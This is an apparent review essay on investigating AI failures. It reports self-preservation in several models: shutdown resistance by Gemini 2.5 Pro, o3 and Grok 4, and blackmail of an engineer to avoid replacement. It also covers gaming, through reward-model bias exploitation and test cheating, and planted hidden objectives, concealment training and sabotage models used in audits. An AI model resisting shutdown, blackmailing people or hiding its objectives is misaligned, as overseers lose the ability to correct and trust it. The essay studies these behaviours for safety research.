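*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning DeepMind's interpretability team could read. Gemini had to run a command repeatedly to collect maths problems, then submit all its answers. At the third problem, it saw a notice that running the command again would shut down the machine, so it couldn't run the command and also finish the task. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's next action was to run the command.

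When Gemini didn't comply, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. It also often wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. An AI judge found this idea in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning and in 89% of those with one. The researchers concluded that it was unclear to Gemini which instruction took priority, and they rewrote the prompt to specify this. The table gives results from 1,000 runs of each version.

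| What Gemini was told, and when the shutdown came | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning, shutdown during the task | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| No advance warning, shutdown after it submits its answers | 100% |

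OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs under each of the last three conditions.

Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not show how often it sabotaged the shutdown, because submitting answers early or saving them also counted as non-compliance. A model that complied in all 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

The successful prompt also changed two things. Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown, so the new prompt told it to keep running the command. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that instruction. The last row is cleaner evidence because it keeps the original instructions and removes only the conflict. A strong drive to survive should have caused resistance there too.

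### Palisade's reply and what remains open

Palisade had also tried clearer prompts, including one that gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but o3 and Grok 4 still resisted, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own test and found that they worked less well than the prompts they had written themselves. Palisade also found more resistance when it moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which is hard to explain as confusion about priorities because OpenAI trains its models to put the system prompt first.

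Still, the two teams largely agree about whether a survival drive explains the behavior. Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning taught some models to prioritize finishing tasks over following instructions. Its researchers told readers of the original report that a survival drive mostly seemed like a poor explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models could have a mild preference for survival, but consider this test too noisy to measure it.

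A reader of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* objected that disabling a shutdown to finish a task follows exactly the reasoning that worries safety researchers, and that developers can't write an exception for every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that the danger is much more manageable if a prompt can set limits that override the task. They disagree about whether more capable models will keep obeying such limits, and tests of 2025 models can't show whether they will.

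*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises the evidence because it relies on one task. In a later Palisade paper that tested thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the other models' results could count against widespread resistance. Its criticism of relying on one task applies equally to DeepMind's more reassuring result.

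### Tracing a wrong answer to words in the prompt

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked whether internal methods could explain failures on ordinary benchmarks. They used IFEval for following instructions, MATH for mathematics, EvalPlus for programming and GAIA2 for long tasks in which an agent uses tools. Their method has four steps:

1. Four language models each propose the first token at which an answer went wrong, and people check the cases where at least two agree.
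2. The researchers look for an alternative token that would have put the answer back on track.
3. They subtract the alternative's logit from the wrong token's. A logit is the score that a model converts into a probability.
4. They work backwards through the layers to find how much each input token and intermediate activation contributed to the difference.

If $h$ is the final activation before the error and $u$ is the output vector for a token, the difference is

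$$\Delta\ell = h\cdot(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}}).$$

The researchers kept only cases where this was greater than 1, so that the model considered the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. The contribution of an earlier activation $h_i$ is approximately

$$R_i = \sum_k h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial h_{i,k}},$$

with modified rules for calculating gradients through the non-linear parts of the network. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the gradients are 1.5 and −4. Its contribution is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−4) = −1, so on balance it favours the right token.

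A user asked for a Shakespearean itinerary, written without commas, for a trip to Japan. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where the alternative was "and". In a larger version of the model, the word "commas" in the request clearly counted against writing a comma, but in Qwen3-0.6B it did not.

Most failures had no usable pair of tokens.

| Benchmark | Model | Failures collected | Suitable for analysis | No valid alternative token |
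|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

On EvalPlus, the researchers excluded another 43.3% of the failures because they couldn't identify the first wrong token. The strict rule about alternatives makes the remaining cases easier to interpret, but it also selects for failures that a single token could have prevented. It may exclude failures where an agent goes wrong through a series of small mistakes.

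### What the attributions explained

On every benchmark except MATH, a map of each input token's contribution was enough to explain most of the suitable cases. Most commonly, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, and sometimes it also gave too much weight to an irrelevant one.

For some failures, the map adds little to what the output already shows. A comma in the output is enough to show that the model didn't follow an instruction to avoid commas. The map locates the neglected word, but it doesn't explain why the model neglected it. It is more informative when the neglected detail isn't obvious or the prompt is long, as with the GAIA2 prompts, which averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

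Tan and colleagues could not explain many of the mathematical errors, even after tracing contributions from layer to layer. In one error, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating $1.0175^{20}$, which is about 1.415, and wrote a 0 after "1.4" instead of a 1. They think explaining this would require following the calculation through individual neurons. Their analysis added up the contributions within each activation, which hides that detail.

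Reading the maps also involved a lot of judgement. Two annotators judged whether each case was explained. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on 71% of cases for IFEval, 50% for MATH and 47% for EvalPlus. After discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. The researchers also looked for distinct types of failure in the traces but found no clear groups.

There is some causal evidence that the method finds influential words. In 60 cases, hiding an average of 1.7 of the highest-ranked input tokens was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token. A simpler gradient method needed 3.7 tokens and failed in a few cases. But a model that stops preferring one wrong token can still give a wrong answer, and the comparison didn't include a person or another model choosing which words to hide.

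Larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the IFEval errors, and in those models the instructions counted more in favour of the right token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine improvement, but some of the shift follows from the arithmetic. The contributions approximately add up to the wrong token's score minus the right token's, which becomes negative when the right token scores higher.

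The researchers suggest using the maps to revise prompts or to emphasise important tokens during training, but they don't test a repaired model. The failures came from models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to leading models, whose remaining errors are probably harder to trace to one word.

### A habit traced to a reward

OpenAI explained a strange but harmless failure by searching its training records. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

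When mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI searched ChatGPT's live traffic. Replies in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy reply had about 78 times as many mentions as any other reply.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, but that only partly explained the creature words. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same training tasks with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with the words higher. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when it reused the models' own answers as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5.

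OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the changes, which would be the best test of the diagnosis. But the reward audit and the spread of goblin mentions during training are stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its diagnosis of GPT-4o's flattery. Goblins were also much easier to study than flattery, because a text search can find them.

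### Blackmail and a gap in safety training

Ambiguous instructions don't explain every apparent attempt at self-preservation. In tests with fictional scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, even when replacement wouldn't interfere with any goal they had been assigned. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause by changing Claude's training data.

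The researchers considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, other training had encouraged it, or safety training had left a gap. They now favour the last. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, with no examples of agents using tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, including stories about dangerous AI.

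Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in scenarios similar to those in three tests. Its average misbehaviour rate on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well, although they were quite unlike the tests.

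Misbehaviour also kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that this training caused it. The experiments are weaker evidence for the gap, because new data can suppress a behaviour without supplying exactly what was missing. The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing training data, even if the explanation is incomplete.

### When behaviour can't settle the question

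A developer usually doesn't need internal evidence when it can reproduce a failure, change the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away. DeepMind could do this by changing the prompt, and Anthropic could do it by changing the training data. Studying activations would have been worth the extra work only if it had revealed something these experiments missed.

Outsiders often can't run such experiments; for example, only OpenAI could audit the goblin reward. Researchers studying an open model may have its weights but not its training records, so its activations may be the best evidence they can get. Palisade had a similar problem with o3 because the model's reasoning was hidden.

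Behaviour is also poor evidence when two explanations predict the same actions. Gemini complied when told that a newer model would replace it. It may have had no strong preference for survival, or it may not have believed the threat. More runs of the same test would not distinguish these possibilities. Palisade Research expects this difficulty to grow as models get better at recognising tests (*Help keep AI under human control*, December 2025). It plans to vary prompts and settings systematically, and to use steering on open models to study their motives.

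One such experiment would repeat the shutdown notice while steering the model to be less aware that it is being tested, a method Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the model then resisted shutdown more, researchers would still need a way to tell whether it was resisting to preserve itself or to finish the maths.

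## What toy tasks and planted failures have contributed

With toy tasks and planted failures, researchers know the correct answer, which they usually don't with real failures. These cases should still be judged as real ones are, by whether they led to better defences than simpler methods did.

### From a toy model to sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) asked how a network could store more features than it has neurons. Its model squeezes $n$ features $x$ into a smaller number $m$ of hidden values $h$, then tries to recover them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) writes it as

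$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \max(0,\, W^{T}h + b),$$

where training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring $y$ as close as possible to $x$.

The smallest example has two features and one hidden value. Let $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The first feature alone gives $h = 1$ and the output (1, 0), and the second alone gives $h = -1$ and the output (0, 1), both of which are correct. Both features together give $h = 0$ and the output (0, 0), so the network loses both. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input in 10,000. A network that used its hidden value only for the first feature would lose the second in one input in 100. Sharing the hidden value is therefore worthwhile when features are rare.

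The toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition* offered a reason why one neuron might respond to both cats and cars. The paper described superposition, and the mixture of clean and confusing neurons, as likely to carry over to real networks, but said this was much less certain for the geometric patterns and learning dynamics it reported. Nick Cammarata's recent work challenges even the first claim.

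Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on small language models in 2023 to try to recover these overlapping features, and had scaled them to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 by 2024.

Two other toy results, the modular-addition circuit and the 2022 name circuit, are now mostly of historical interest. The name circuit chooses the name that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Later researchers reused methods from these results and compared new findings with them. They checked whether other networks add in the same way, and Leo Gao judges newer circuits by how much smaller they are than the name circuit. The name circuit also contained backup attention heads that took over when researchers disabled the main ones, an early sign that removing a component can mislead researchers about what it does. None of the defences against jailbreaks, invented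 facts or misuse in the earlier cases came from either circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing autoencoder features on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe that used only a few of these features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as synonyms for its key words.

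An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder's reconstruction also lost some of the information, since a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than one trained on the originals.

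The autoencoder had exposed a flaw in the data before the comparison began. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws, which presumably improved the linear probe too. It still decided to give basic autoencoder research a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in autoencoders.

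*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in a broader test of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then checked whether including autoencoder probes among the candidates improved results on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Including it brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, it also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. One autoencoder probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for materials used in scientific experiments.

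The choice of baseline affected these results considerably. Autoencoder probes at first looked better when they could use every token in a text, but Kantamneni and colleagues matched their performance with an ordinary probe that could also weigh every token. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe their results as substantially more negative than those they posted a few months earlier. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, agrees that the baseline mattered in this study but warns against using it to explain away every positive result, because other studies also differ in their features and classifiers.

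*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent reply that left out the concept scored 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
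|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's feature raised its detection score to 0.917, so much of its trouble with detection came from choosing the wrong feature. But counting words did about as well, so the test texts must have been fairly easy to tell apart. Choosing features better did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues blame the poor results partly on the automatic descriptions of features, which often pick up particular words and miss broader ideas.

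Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that excuse in *Steering LLMs?* and found some support for it. They matched features to the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, steering then did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA is also generous to steering, because the two methods steered towards different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

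Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage", which makes it less attractive in a product than in research. Consistent with this, the misuse filters at Anthropic and Google use plain probes, while autoencoders have so far been most useful for noticing things nobody had thought to label, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data.

### An auditing game with a hidden objective

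A method's ability to find something unexpected is hard to score unless somebody already knows what is there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues solved this problem by planting a hidden objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly, so it exploited their supposed biases. Researchers later tested natural language autoencoders on the same model.

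The researchers needed to show that they had planted an objective rather than a set of separate habits. The model also exploited five biases that it had read about but that were left out of its later training. When a news article in the prompt described a new bias, the model sometimes exploited that too, and did so more often than when the article attributed the same kind of preference to someone else, such as mathematicians.

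Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and a large sample of training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was an invented document about the biases. The fourth could only send the model prompts.

| Team | Restrictions | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | An autoencoder feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
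| 2 | None | Odd behaviours and prewritten openings, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | No autoencoders | Prewritten openings, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | No weights or training data | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The first team's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which autoencoder features became active, and found the invented documents through one of them. This was weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appeared. Marks and colleagues entered the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which compares the meanings of texts using a small separate model, and one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. The search had no access to the audited model, so it could not have found the document by detecting the model's hidden knowledge, and the autoencoder feature may also have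 been responding to the topic.

The autoencoder did better in further tests. When the query was an example of the strange behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, semantic search usually failed to find the documents, but the features still led to them. Two of the bias features were active on more than 90% of the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, even in ordinary conversations. These features had some connection to the model's own behaviour as well as to text about AI.

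The third team used only the model's outputs and the training data. It wrote the beginning of a private note in the model's name, and some of the model's continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study of them. This suggests that lacking the data hurt the fourth team more than lacking activations. But only one team worked under each of these conditions, and the teams differed in size and experience, so comparing their hours isn't a reliable way to rank the methods.

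### Fifty-six models to audit

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can, and in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent many more models to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Each behaviour came in four versions, because the model learned it from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then went through one of two kinds of training against confessing.

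The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, written with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prewritten openings, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
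| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods. They did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to use them without the helper, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders helped the investigator find one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone, but two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced a directly relevant feature for the format of programming problems,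 but the investigator saw it and asked general questions about puzzles.

More worryingly, steering towards honesty failed because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues could recognise the confessions as false because they had planted the real faults. Someone investigating an ordinary model might have reported similar confessions as a discovery.

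### Emergent misalignment and its personas

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment unexpectedly in the laboratory. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it became malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. They had planted the insecure code but not the general malice, so only part of the failure had a known answer against which to check an explanation.

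In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers had the same effect, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

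To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on the same prompts and measured how much each of 2.1 million autoencoder features had risen on average.
2. They took the 1,000 most promising features from this comparison and steered the original model with each one.
3. They kept ten that strongly increased misalignment in the original model, and confirmed that steering in the opposite direction reduced it in the fine-tuned ones.
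4. They read the texts that activated these features most.

One feature, the "toxic persona", controlled the behaviour most strongly and was active in every misaligned model examined. On this account, the bad advice strengthened a character the model could already represent, and that character then affected its answers on other subjects, which explains why such narrow training had such broad effects. Persona vectors are based on a similar idea.

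Later work supports the account in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four open models. Steering with single features made normal models misaligned in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned ones close to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found stories about villains and domination. They did not train a model without such stories, so the match doesn't prove that the stories cause the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona before any misaligned training and compares its effects with those of random directions.

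Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Harmless data worked even when it was unrelated to safety, and a developer could have tried it without knowing about personas. The toxic persona feature is more promising as an early warning, because it sometimes rose before misbehaviour appeared in the team's standard test. But that test had only 44 prompts, and a larger one might have detected the change just as early.

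There is less evidence about ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Training on human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. But the 2025 study of inoculation prompting dealt with emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning, so the effect is not confined to training on invented bad advice. Developers have good reason to check for it after training that can reward cheating, though what they find will probably be less dramatic than the laboratory examples.

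### Explanations of random networks

Persona features passed a causal test, but many plausible explanations are never tested this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance.

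The same thing can happen with a neural network. The paper took BERT, an older language model, replaced its trained weights with random ones, and ran 300 film reviews through it. Many components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 unrelated components would produce about 50 such correlations by chance, and a standard statistical correction removes most of them.

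A probe on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because the activations do contain information that predicts sentiment. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations tend to accompany the word "awful", though the network itself has not learned anything about sentiment. The paper cites similar results for other methods, including sparse autoencoders that found apparently meaningful features in untrained networks.

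The proposed check is to repeat the analysis on networks with random weights. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks scores as well, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Versions of this test that shuffle the labels or rotate the activations at one layer take less compute, so researchers can use them on large models too. Steering needs a similar comparison with random directions.

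This check can't be used to choose between two explanations that both beat a random network. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the same answer. Either route is enough to produce the answer when everything else is disabled. But if a researcher disables just one route, the model still gives the answer, so that route looks irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem, and reports that exhaustive searches of toy models have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Disabling both routes together would expose the mistake, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which combinations to try.

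The risk of accepting a false explanation is greatest with real failures. Anyone can test a claim about modular addition on every sum, and the people who planted a hidden objective can check an auditor's answer against it. Nobody can check in this way whether Claude Mythos 5 privately doubted that its targets were simulated. Anthropic took the sensible precaution of comparing its readings with matched text, but that can only show that something differed. A working defence offers some protection against self-deception because it has to succeed on new cases. But according to the paper, even a practical benchmark can give a meaningless method a good score if it lacks a random comparison.

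### How closely planted failures resemble real ones

Knowing the cause of a planted failure is useful only if the failure resembles the ones people want to solve, and planted failures may be too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A fault that built up gradually over a long training process may leave no such trace. The hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game also depended on training documents that stated it outright, and three teams won by finding them. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o came from several changes that each looked beneficial, so a search of its training data would probably not have found anything so explicit.

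In other ways, planted failures may be too hard to find. Researchers usually train models with planted failures to hide their faults, whereas GPT-4o flattered people openly, and the models that attacked real systems wrote down most of what they were doing. Anthropic has also tried an audit without deliberate concealment, using three models trained to sabotage the company's internal work by deleting data or breaking code.

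How researchers plant a fault greatly affects how often an audit finds it. Averaged over all the tools in *AuditBench*, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the fault from documents and received the weaker secrecy training. On models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training, the investigator succeeded 22.2% of the time, and most tools did worse than plain chat. A researcher who had tested only the first kind would have concluded that internal tools help. Nobody knows which kind is closer to a fault that develops by itself, so these success rates are a poor estimate of how many real faults an audit would catch. They are more useful for identifying weak tools, such as steering towards honesty.
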